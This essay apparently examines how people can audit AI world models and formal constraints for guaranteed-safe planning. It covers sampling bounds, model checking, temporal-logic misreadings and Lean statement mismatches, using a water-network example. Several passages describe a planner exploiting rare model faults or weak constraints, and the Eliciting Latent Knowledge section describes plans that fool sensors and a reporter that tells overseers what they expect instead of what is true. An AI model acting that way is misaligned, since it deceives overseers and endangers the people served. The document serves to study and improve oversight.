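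An assertion in Cyc can be true or false by itself, but a single parameter in a learned model can't. Someone could read all 685 billion parameters of the language model DeepSeek-V3 without checking anything. The arithmetic below therefore applies only to models made of parts that can be checked individually.

### The cost of reading everything

A world model might have ten million parts, where a part is one statement that can be right or wrong, such as the diameter of a pipe. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 830,000 hours, or about 460 working years of 1,800 hours. Five minutes is a reasonable guess because Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to build, or between 2 and 20 minutes per assertion.

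Easy facts take less time to check. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) timed people checking facts about films. Identifying the film or person a fact referred to took about 45 seconds, and verifying the fact took another 25. At 70 seconds each, checking ten million parts would take 108 working years. Checking ten facts about the same film together would reduce that to about 46, because the reviewer has to identify the film only once. Checking Wikidata would take around 33,000 years at the same pace.

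### What a clean sample allows

Suppose reviewers instead pick 3,000 of the ten million parts at random, spend 250 hours on them and find no faults. If a share $p$ of all parts were faulty, the chance of drawing $n$ sound ones would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for operations where a disastrous complication hasn't happened yet. For the model, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, which still allows up to 10,000 faults.

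The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 43 of 71 defects. If people reviewing a world model did no better, the same clean sample would allow about 25,000 faults.

The sample needed to estimate a fault rate hardly depends on the model's size. Gao and colleagues found that the checking time stayed nearly the same as a collection of facts grew from 26 million to 130 million. For a collection that was 99% accurate, 20 to 30 facts were enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points. In a model with ten million parts, however, a margin of five percentage points is equivalent to 500,000 parts.

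Ruling out a small number of faults takes far more reading. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten faults, reviewers would have to read 2.6 million parts. For a single fault they would have to read 9.5 million, and reading the rest of the model would take little more work.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) write in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that people who check training data usually inspect small samples and seldom justify the sample size. They propose acceptance sampling, in which inspectors decide whether a batch passes instead of estimating its error rate. This can halve the sample needed for the same statistical guarantee, but the guarantee still concerns the batch's error rate.

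### Looking things up and searching for plans

A low fault rate is very useful to someone who consults the model at random. If the bound holds, a clerk who looks up one random entry at a time will get a wrong answer at most once in a thousand lookups. Questions that each draw on 100 random parts would go wrong up to 10% of the time, which is still tolerable for some purposes.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 faults make a harmful or impossible plan score well. The clerk would meet one of them about once in 100,000 lookups, and a random sample of 3,000 parts would miss all 100 of them 97% of the time. But a planner compares plans that draw on every region of the model and selects for those that score well. If its search reaches any of the 100, it will probably return a plan that depends on the fault. The search may not reach them, since some of the searches that Tian and colleagues tracked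 did little harm, but the sample gives no reason to expect that it won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The rule above gives a weaker 95% bound of three failures per million miles. They add that even this inference could fail if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

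### Faults between parts

A world model with ten million parts has about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs of parts. At five minutes a pair, reading them all would take more than two billion working years. The parts in most pairs don't interact, but reviewers who check one part at a time will miss faults in how the others do.

Suppose one survey of the water network measured ground heights from an old benchmark, and a later survey used a new benchmark two metres higher. Each height is correct relative to its own benchmark. But where a tank's height comes from one survey and its customers' heights come from the other, the model's pressure estimate is off by about 3 pounds per square inch, which is enough to put a hospital below its minimum pressure.

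A computer can check pairs for contradictions much faster than a person, but it finds only those it can recognise. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) discusses a check for things filed under two types that can't both apply. The check gives only a lower bound on the number of errors, because it misses mistakes such as a painter filed as a person and an athlete, since someone can be both. The mismatched benchmarks would pass too, since the two sets of heights don't contradict each other. Engineers can also run tests that cover settings in pairs, as they did for the planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, but this is practical only for a limited number of settings.

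Cyc's staff checked each assertion by hand, but nobody could check every conclusion a program could draw from them. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions.

Most of the assertions are also true only by default, like "people love their children". If every step in an argument held 99% of the time, independently of the others, a hundred-step argument would hold 37% of the time, and Cyc often produces arguments that long. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong. Their safeguard is that Cyc records every step and the origin of every fact, so people can audit any conclusion they care about. This is a good safeguard, but it works only after the system has reached a conclusion, so for a planner it would be a form of plan review.

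Audits of medical vocabularies suggest that errors are more common where parts combine. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* (Halper, Perl and colleagues, 2017) surveys such audits. In SNOMED CT's section on bleeding, 39% of the concepts that belonged to more than one group had errors, compared with 9% of the others. The rate was 27% for concepts in two groups, 41% for those in three and 64% for those in four or more. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, because a complicated entry has more details that an editor can get wrong.

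### When a sample tells reviewers more

Sampling is much better at rejecting a bad model than at approving a good one. In *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*, an expert reviewed 100 randomly chosen concepts from SNOMED CT's section on medical specimens and found problems in 14. If 14% of a model's parts are faulty, a random sample of 30, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon, has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty part.

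A sample also proves more when many parts come from the same source. Suppose 1,000 conversion scripts each produced 10,000 of the model's parts. Reading one part from each script takes 83 hours and exposes every script whose output is always wrong. *KGEval* (2016) similarly uses logical connections between facts, so that people's verdicts on a few facts are evidence about others.

Cyc has an extreme example of a shared source. Its staff would have needed about a hundred million rules to record, for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, that the two are different, such as moose and mice. Instead, they imported the standard biological classification and added one rule saying that any two groups are separate unless one includes the other. Reviewers can read one rule carefully, but a rule or script that fails only in unusual conditions is still hard to catch, because most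 of what it produces is correct. For example, the straight line for pump 17 fitted every measured flow.

Reviewers can also choose to check the parts that matter most. In *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024) audited DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, by giving priority to facts that later tasks would use. If a year's pump schedules depended on only 20,000 of the ten million parts, one person could read them all in about a year. But those 20,000 are difficult to identify because they depend on the plans.

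Reviewers can instead look where faults are likely. *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* describes an audit of SNOMED CT's section on eyes and vision. Experts suspected that concepts linked to others only by their place in the hierarchy were missing relationships, and found that 42 of 96 were. So were 24 of 96 other concepts, which means a reviewer who checked only the suspicious group would have missed many faults.

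### What audits have found

A model with 10,000 faults in ten million parts would be 99.9% accurate, which is more accurate than the knowledge bases that people have measured. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) gives an accuracy of 91% for a set of sports facts from the knowledge base NELL and 85% for a set from DBpedia. Builders of a planner's model would presumably take more care, but medical vocabularies are also built with a lot of care. Lee and colleagues audited 58 Canadian additions to SNOMED CT, all concerning CT scans, and found at least one potential problem in 38.

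Many of those problems concerned wording or house rules and would seldom affect a plan. Auditors also disagree about what counts as a fault. When the three researchers separately classified ten of the problems, they all agreed on only six. *Detecting Role Errors in the Gene Hierarchy of the NCI Thesaurus* found 390 gene concepts with missing information in a cancer vocabulary. It treats these only as potential errors until the vocabulary's curators confirm them, because curators know design policies that an outside auditor may not.

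Fixing reported errors doesn't reliably reduce the total number of errors. Halper and colleagues audited part of SNOMED CT's specimen section in 2004 and again in 2009, after its editors had fixed the errors reported the first time. The newer version had as many faulty concepts as the old one. Some fixes had introduced new errors, and some newly added concepts were wrong. In 20 years of such work, the team had never seen a vocabulary become free of errors.

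Omissions are harder to find than wrong entries, because a reviewer who goes through the parts sees only what is there. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) cites research in which 69% to 99% of the entries in popular knowledge bases lacked some kind of fact that similar entries had. In 2016, Wikidata listed a father for only 2% of the people in it. If the water model left out an old main that joins two districts, the planner could drain one district while trying to fill the other, even if every pipe description in the model were correct.

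AI could do much of the reading, but it makes many mistakes. Marchesin and colleagues (2026) asked four open language models to judge facts from memory. On the sports facts, the models missed 22% to 57% of the false ones and rejected 9% to 28% of the true ones. Across the test collections, their estimates of overall accuracy were off by up to 45%. Using their verdicts to sort facts into groups of similar reliability still reduced the human checking effort by 11% to 54%.

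These were small or older models that could not look anything up, and current ones should do far better. Suppose a checker caught 90% of the faults in the ten-million-part model and wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound parts. People would have to read about 109,000 flagged parts, which would take one person roughly five years instead of 460, but 1,000 faults would remain in the model for a planner to find.

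### Does the model have to be that large?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to worries about size by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where people will use the system. A model for keeping water pressure within limits needs pipes, pumps and tanks, but not what the pipes cost or who installed them. If 10,000 parts are enough, one person can read the whole model in less than half a working year, so nobody has to sample and the 3/n rule is irrelevant.

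This is the best answer to the arithmetic above, and it is probably right for narrow specifications. But it doesn't remove the interaction faults, since 10,000 parts still form 50 million pairs. It also depends on people leaving out the right things. Someone who drops the record of who installed the pipes may not know that one contractor used a joint that fails when pressure changes rapidly, as it might under a cost-saving schedule. Experienced engineers can usually say what matters for a limit on water pressure, but they would have few grounds for leaving anything out if the specification were as broad as preventing serious harm to people.

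## How can people review a world model they cannot read in full?

A world model as broad as the one davidad has in mind would be too long to read, and a random sample would miss its rare faults. People can still divide it up, query it, search it and test it. How well this works depends partly on whether the model is learned from data or written as a program. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), learned models are accurate but hard to verify, while programs are easier to verify but somebody has to write one for each environment.

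### Are programs readable because people could have written them?

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a person describes a small world's rules in plain language and a language model turns them into a program. The system accepts the program only if it has the right form and never breaks declared conditions in test runs. On three worlds with known rules, accepted programs exactly predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one step at a time made at least one error in every run.

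These checks can't show whether the rules are right. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none handled every case correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues warn of a "confidently-wrong teacher", a world whose rules are subtly wrong.

They call their programs human-readable, but experience with hand-written models suggests that people can't always review what people could have written. The preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005), from the automated planning conference ICAPS, reports that most errors in planning systems are in the domain models. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (2010), Cesta, Finzi and colleagues write that even engineers and scientists struggle to validate space-mission models by inspection. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people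 missed most of the hidden defects in short Python functions.

The author of a line of code knows why it is there and what they chose to leave out, but a reviewer of machine-written code has only the line. A variable called "valve_open" shows what the author meant, but the number stored in it may have nothing to do with the valve. The main advantage of code is that people can run it, change one thing and run it again, or search it with another program.

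### Dividing the model among reviewers

Reviewers can split a large model into modules, each small enough for one person to understand and each with a stated interface. In the water network, a module could be a district. Its interface would list the flow and head at the mains where water enters, the units, and the benchmark for heights. One team checks that the district behaves correctly for any permitted flow and head at its edge, and another checks how the districts connect. If the interfaces had listed the different benchmarks used in the two surveys, a program could have prevented their heights from being combined.

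Splitting a world model into modules greatly reduces the number of interactions to check. A model with ten million parts, split into 10,000 modules of 1,000, has about five billion pairs of parts within modules and 50 million pairs of modules. Together, these are about a ten-thousandth of the number of pairs in the undivided model. Most modules also interact directly with only a few others.

Dividing the world model into layers further reduces how much people have to read. A commenter on davidad's post summarised his world model as running from quantum chemistry at the bottom to everyday objects at the top. For the water network, an upper layer might replace a district's thousands of pipes with one curve relating inflow to pressure. People who plan for the whole region would read only the curves, but somebody has to confirm that each curve follows from the detailed model of the pipes.

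That confirmation is hard to automate. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) used language models to write simplified versions of detailed planning models. Software checked the syntax and tried to find a plan, then experts compared each result with a sample solution. The experts were necessary because a planning model can have several correct simplifications, and the language models often chose different names from those in the sample.

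Version control keeps reviews up to date. Ammann's programme calls for a repository for formal models that would identify which constraint two conflicting edits violate, whereas ordinary tools show only which lines of text differ. It would also check new facts without rechecking everything else. When an engineer changes a pump, reviewers would need to review again only the pump's module and the modules that depend on its interface.

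The review record that davidad proposes would also show how much independent checking took place. For example, it would show if twelve engineers approved a module but only one reviewed it and the other eleven deferred to that person.

Reviewing the modules separately works only if their interfaces list every way the modules affect each other. If the interfaces between two water districts list only steady flow and head, two teams can each approve a correct model of their own district and still miss that a valve closing quickly in one can send a pressure surge that bursts a pipe in the other. The districts might also share a power line that neither interface lists, so pumps modeled as independent would fail together if the line failed.

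### Asking the model what it predicts

Reviewers can also ask what the model predicts without studying how it works. If the model is a program, they can, for example, set tank 30 to half full, switch off pump 12 at seven in the morning and run the program. The output is the prediction a planner would use. But they can ask only about quantities the program includes, and they have to think of the right questions.

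Reviewers may get a misleading answer from a neural network even when they ask a good question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to futures that look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The network may contain information about the tampering, but the predicted images won't show it.

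Suppose a learned model of a water system predicts only gauge readings. One plan closes a valve just past a gauge, so the gauge shows high pressure while the street beyond the valve has no water. To predict that reading, the model may have to represent the closed valve somewhere in its internal numbers. The utility would like to use those numbers to find out whether the customers on that street have water.

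The obvious method is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions from the first network's internal numbers, using cases where engineers know the answer. But two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One works out from the internal numbers whether water reaches the customers. The other works out what an engineer looking at the gauges would believe, which is correct in every training case. For the plan that closes the valve, the first reporter answers that water does not reach the customers, and the second answers that it does.

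More training cases of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Engineers could close some valves on purpose, send people to check them, and train the reporter on what they found. That would teach the reporter about closed valves, but perhaps not about misleading readings that nobody had thought to stage.

Questions can still be useful despite this problem. In a talk on the same subject, Christiano argues that reliable answers would do much to help people deploy powerful AI safely, even if people could get them only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows. But a reassuring answer about a learned model is weak evidence until engineers can tell the two reporters apart.

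### Looking for predictions that surprise people

Some of the AI services that davidad proposes would generate trajectories (predicted courses of events) that the formal model allows but people would find very surprising. A reviewer who sees one of these trajectories either finds a fault in the model or learns something about the world.

Suppose the water utility has just installed pump 23, which lifts water from tank 8 to tank 9, 30 metres higher. Tank 8 supplies the district around a hospital. The real pump has a non-return valve that stops water from running back down when the pump is off, but the model leaves out the valve. Everything else in the model is correct. Because the pump is new, last year's records contain nothing about it.

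In the model, tank 9 can therefore refill tank 8 without using any power. At noon, tank 8 holds 500 cubic metres and its district uses 100 an hour. To avoid expensive afternoon power, the planner switches off every pump that feeds tank 8 until six o'clock. The model predicts that tank 8 will stay at 500 because 100 cubic metres an hour will run down through the idle pump 23, but the tank will actually be empty by five.

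Before the utility approves the model, a surprise-generating service might produce a trajectory in which the water level in tank 8 stays constant for six hours with all its supply pumps off. An engineer who wonders where the water comes from would trace it to pump 23 and discover the missing valve, even if nobody had suspected the valve beforehand. But a flat line is easy to overlook on a screen showing 60 tanks, so the service has to show the flows as well.

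In the ICAPS workshop papers, Bedrax-Weiss, Frank and colleagues describe a similar fault in a real planning model of tanks and pipes for petroleum products. Before seeing any plan, they wrote a test requiring one batch that started in tank A3 to pass through the only pipe connected to that tank. The test failed because the plan put the batch into a pipe that isn't connected to A3. The model lacked a rule specifying which tanks each pipe connects to.

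*UniDomain* (2025) automates this kind of review for robots. A language model writes a planning model and five test problems, and a planner tries to solve them. Another language model then reads the plan for the hardest problem the planner solved and looks for steps that violate physics or common sense. The system uses its objections to repair the planning model, and discards the planning model if it can't be repaired.

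This method misses errors that look ordinary. Pump 17 running at low flow all night would not surprise many people, and neither would the realistic false predictions in Tian and colleagues' Wall task. Correct predictions can also look strange, as when the cheapest safe schedule fills a distant tank first, and somebody has to investigate each one. If the service finds nothing, reviewers still cannot bound the remaining faults, because they don't know what share of the strange trajectories it would have found.

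### Searching for a bad plan

A model checker is a program that searches the states a model can reach for a violation of a stated condition. If it finds one, it returns the events that lead to it, which in a planning model form a plan. Cesta and colleagues describe how engineers repair the model and search again until no undesirable plan remains. Unlike testing, which can only reveal errors, a completed search can prove that the model contains no violation of that condition.

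In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues demonstrate their testing method on a deliberately small model of a planetary rover that drills, transmits its results and recharges. They asked a checker for any plan ending in a transmission, and it returned one in which the rover transmits before it drills. The model allowed this because it did not require the data buffer to be full before a transmission.

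After they fixed that, the checker found no plan at all. Drilling and transmitting use 100 units of power, exactly what the starting charge of 75 and the recharge of 25 provide, but the model also requires a reserve of 10. They raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity to match. The checker then found an acceptable plan, and another search confirmed that no plan transmits without drilling first.

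To find the error at pump 23, engineers need to ask the checker a question whose answer they know independently of the model, such as whether water can flow backwards through an idle pump. The checker then returns a schedule in which water flows backwards through pump 23. Asking whether any permitted schedule lets tank 8 run dry would not reveal the error. The checker would find no such schedule, because in the model water comes back from tank 9.

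That question covers all 40 pumps. Once the engineers add the valve, a completed search can prove that the model no longer allows backflow through any of them. But somebody has to think of backflow first, and a surprising trajectory could give them the idea.

#### How far the search can reach

Havelund and colleagues also checked the planning model for Earth Observer 1, a NASA satellite. The model has about 7,300 lines and more than 100 activities. Its designers worried that one activity might write to the data recorder while another was reading from it. The checker explored 2.5 billion states in eight hours on eight processors and found no such conflict, but it didn't cover every state. By comparison, the usual method was to inspect around 100 plans by hand.

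The example water network has $10^{60}$ states even with ten levels per tank. Havelund and colleagues' tool drops the parts of a model that can't affect the question being checked, which would help when checking for backflow. If backflow through pump 23 depended on two tanks and four pumps, the checker would need to explore only 10 × 10 × 2⁴ = 1,600 states. The tool would help less when checking whether the hospital always has enough pressure, because that depends on far more of the network.

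Their tool also left out times, durations and real numbers, which a hydraulic model needs. Cesta and colleagues used a checker with clocks for a planner that schedules the Mars Express spacecraft, so a checker can handle durations. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, considers the main challenge to be making a model accurate enough to be useful and small enough to search. Rounding tank levels to ten steps makes the model of the network smaller, but it could also hide a violation.

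Model checkers can raise false alarms too. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, give the example of a diver who must photograph an underwater cave and return. An unrestricted search finds that the diver can swim in with one tank of air and drown. A planner would never return that sequence, because it doesn't achieve the goal. Shrinah and Eder make the same criticism of an early study of spacecraft planning, where the bad plan the checker found left out one of the five data-producing activities the planner had to schedule.

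To remove false alarms, engineers may add needless restrictions that introduce real faults. Shrinah and Eder avoid false alarms by searching only for plans that both violate the safety condition and reach the goal. For the diver, this search finds none. But each result covers one starting state and one goal, and assumes that the planner adds no unnecessary steps. A water utility that replans every half hour would need a new search each time the tank levels changed.

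A model checker also can't find rules that are written into the planner instead of the model. Cesta and colleagues' planner enforces some limits in its own code, including the requirement of two to five orbits between maintenance periods. Someone who reviewed only the domain model would not see that requirement.

### Comparing predictions with measurements and known science

Reviewers can test a model's predictions on data not used to build it. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded moves in a similar way during construction. A language model writes a program from a game's rules and some randomly played games. Each recorded move becomes a test, and the language model keeps repairing the program until the program passes every test or the attempts run out. A planner using these programs matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5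 Pro in nine of ten games.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how such a test can miss a fault. He added a rule to a small chess-like game: if neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of those between competent planners. There is a 36% chance that it decides none of the games in a random sample of 40, and a 0.6% chance for a sample of 200, so a model without the rule could pass with perfect accuracy. A planner whose model lacked the rule scored 40.4% against one whose model included it, while two planners with the rule in their models were almost even.

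The language models did not work out the missing rule when given more examples. When the written description included the rule, every program passed, and the planners using those programs played almost evenly with the reference planner. For a water utility, this suggests that a complete list of valves may help more than another year of gauge readings.

Aguilar Martín also built a game in which a faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. When he replaced one of those 2,000 games with one played by a trusted planner, the test exposed the fault. A search that used no planner found it after exploring 17 states. Both methods compared the model with the game's true rules, which he had written. A utility has no such reference, so it would have to check its model by operating or inspecting the network.

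A small world model can be checked in every reachable state. One check of a tic-tac-toe program compared it with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that, for larger systems, many different models may fit the same few observations.

Engineers can check the model against known science where they have no measurements. For example, they can compare its friction losses with the standard formula at flows nobody has recorded. Such checks would also have caught pump 17's impossible efficiency at zero flow, but not the missing valve at pump 23, because water running downhill through an open pipe is physically possible.

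### How much can AI reviewers add?

AI could write the modules, generate the surprising trajectories and suggest questions for a model checker. But it has improved faster at writing working code than at writing correct models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which older language models usually wrote planning models with valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), coding agents using current models wrote 3D scenes whose code ran nearly every time on most tasks. The scenes were often not physically coherent, though, and repairing code that failed to run increased how often the code ran much more than it improved the scenes.

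A second AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models from different companies made forecasts, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among people it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If each of $n$ forecasters has errors of the same size and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as good as that of

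$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The language models in that study are now old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

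AI reviewers from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a stronger correlation between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. Using a different kind of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of a specialised grading model's confident errors.

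These studies cover forecasts, multiple-choice questions and grading, so they don't show how often AI reviewers would miss the same fault in a world model. But shared errors could leave many more faults undetected. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 1,000 of a model's 10,000 faults. A second reviewer that also catches 90% would leave 100 undetected if its errors were independent of the first's, but 600 if it missed 60% of the faults that the first one missed.

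*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines the faults that one AI reviewer misses and another catches. A utility could find out which faults each of its own reviewers misses by planting known faults in a copy of the world model, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

AI reviewers are most useful when they produce something that people or simple programs can check. If one reports that the model omits a valve on pump 23, an engineer can compare the model with the pump, but the engineer has no similar way to confirm a report that a module has no faults. davidad warns that reading a language model's explanation can't replace understanding the formal model, because such explanations are often untrue. The review record should therefore list an engineer who has read only the explanation as deferring to the AI.

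## Can reviewers tell what a formal objective or constraint permits?

A world model may be too long to read, but many constraints fit on one line. Engineers often write constraints on plans in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats the predicted outcome as a sequence of states, which in the water network means one state per hour. It adds four main operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if":

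| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G x | x holds in every state from now on ("always") |
| F x | x holds at least once, now or later ("eventually") |
| X x | x holds in the next state |
| x U y | y eventually holds, and x holds until then ("until") |

### A pump rule without "always"

Suppose tank 8 counts as low when it is less than a quarter full, and the utility writes this constraint:

$$\text{low} \rightarrow (\text{pump} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{full})$$

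In English, the formula reads "if tank 8 is low, its pump runs until the tank is full." Without a G in front, it checks only in the first hour whether the tank is low, though most engineers would take the English sentence as a standing rule. If the tank is half full at midnight, the formula is true whatever happens later. The planner can let the tank become low at ten in the morning and leave the pump off until power is cheap again at night. This costs less than refilling the tank at once, so minimizing cost favors it.

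The standing rule is G(low → (pump U full)). Even this version lets the pump keep running once the tank is full, because U doesn't require the first condition to stop when the second one starts. The cost of electricity usually discourages that. But if the price falls below zero on a windy night, the planner would earn money by pumping, and only a separate limit on the tank's level would prevent an overflow.

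### Testing people on specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) permits. STL is a relative of LTL that handles measured quantities and time limits. The 62 participants came mostly from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a simple grid game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

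This task is very close to what an input reviewer does, since the question is about all the plans a specification allows. Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading would have scored about 50%.

Most errors were in the dangerous direction. When a specification allowed blue to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were very confident whether or not they were right. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with better scores (rank correlation 0.28).

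The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so the symbols weren't the main problem. Siu and colleagues review an earlier study in which students of Z, another specification language, also had less trouble recognising symbols than working out what a specification meant. The students recognised the symbols 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted partly specified operations 63% of the time.

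A utility's safety team would have more training, more time and more at stake than these participants, so it would probably score above 45%. But the game was much easier than a water network, because the red players never moved and the longest specification had 49 symbols.

People with more training do better, though not reliably. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave LTL questions to students on a university logic course and to 29 researchers who had seen LTL before. The project began after two of the team heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk and make a mistake that nobody in the audience noticed.

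| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the pump rule. Many people reading formulas missed that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, and a few thought that x must stop when y starts. Others thought a formula about a red light meant that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies it.

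A researcher with an independent 15% chance of misreading each formula would have a 96% chance of misreading at least one in a set of 20. The error rate for real specifications should be lower, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had already caused trouble. However, they also found signs that some people had reached correct answers through mistaken beliefs.

Teaching has not yet fixed this. *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems themselves. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attempt, an LTL tutor built around the known misconceptions.

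### Judging examples instead of formulas

A more promising remedy is to show people short sequences of events and ask whether each one is acceptable. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program infers the formula from a user's answers. In the paper's example, the user accepts a sequence in which a robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same moment. The program then picks a formula that fits these answers, compares it with others that also fit, and asks the user about a sequence that some of these formulas allow and others rule out.

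If each answer ruled out half of the remaining formulas, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million. For tank 8, one question would distinguish the pump rule with "always" from the one without it. The program would show an engineer a day on which the tank starts half full, becomes low at ten, and gets no water until night. The engineer can quickly reject that day, even if they have never seen a temporal formula.

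This is plan review on a small scale, but it avoids much of the usual difficulty because each example can be short and can differ from the others on just one point. The method assumes that the user answers correctly and that the right formula is among the candidates. Its questions also can't cover anything missing from the candidate formulas.

Experts also find generated examples useful. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas for dangerous road situations, which were checked with a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. The examples exposed gaps between the formulas and what their writers intended, even though the writers had backgrounds in logic. This evidence comes from the writers' own experience rather than a controlled trial. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing examples alongside specifications, but did not test this.

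### Reading the theorem and trusting the proof

Mathematics is the most favorable setting for checking a formal statement and trusting a machine with the rest. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to follow the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person then needs to understand only "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions".

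Reviewers can have far less to read if they check a formal statement instead of its proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The hypothesis itself can be stated in one sentence. When Anthropic had its Claude models write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line Lean statement of the goal.

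But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The mistake is fairly safe, since every attempt to prove the statement will fail and sooner or later somebody will wonder why.

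A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero by requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than 0, but types "less than". No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem covers no cases. It is still true, and the kernel accepts a proof of a line or two.

Constraints on a planner behave the same way. If a constraint is so strict that no plan can meet it, the planner returns no plan and people investigate. If it is too weak, the planner returns a plan, possibly with a valid proof that the plan meets the constraint.

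#### The OpenAI manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with some Lean code. The company withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's post confirms that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. The withdrawals support machine checking, because a kernel catches a wrong sign in a proof step.

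According to Xena's post, around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (about 13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and some formalisations were probably unfinished. Still, a reader who knew only that one of these papers came with checked code would think the kernel had confirmed more than it had.

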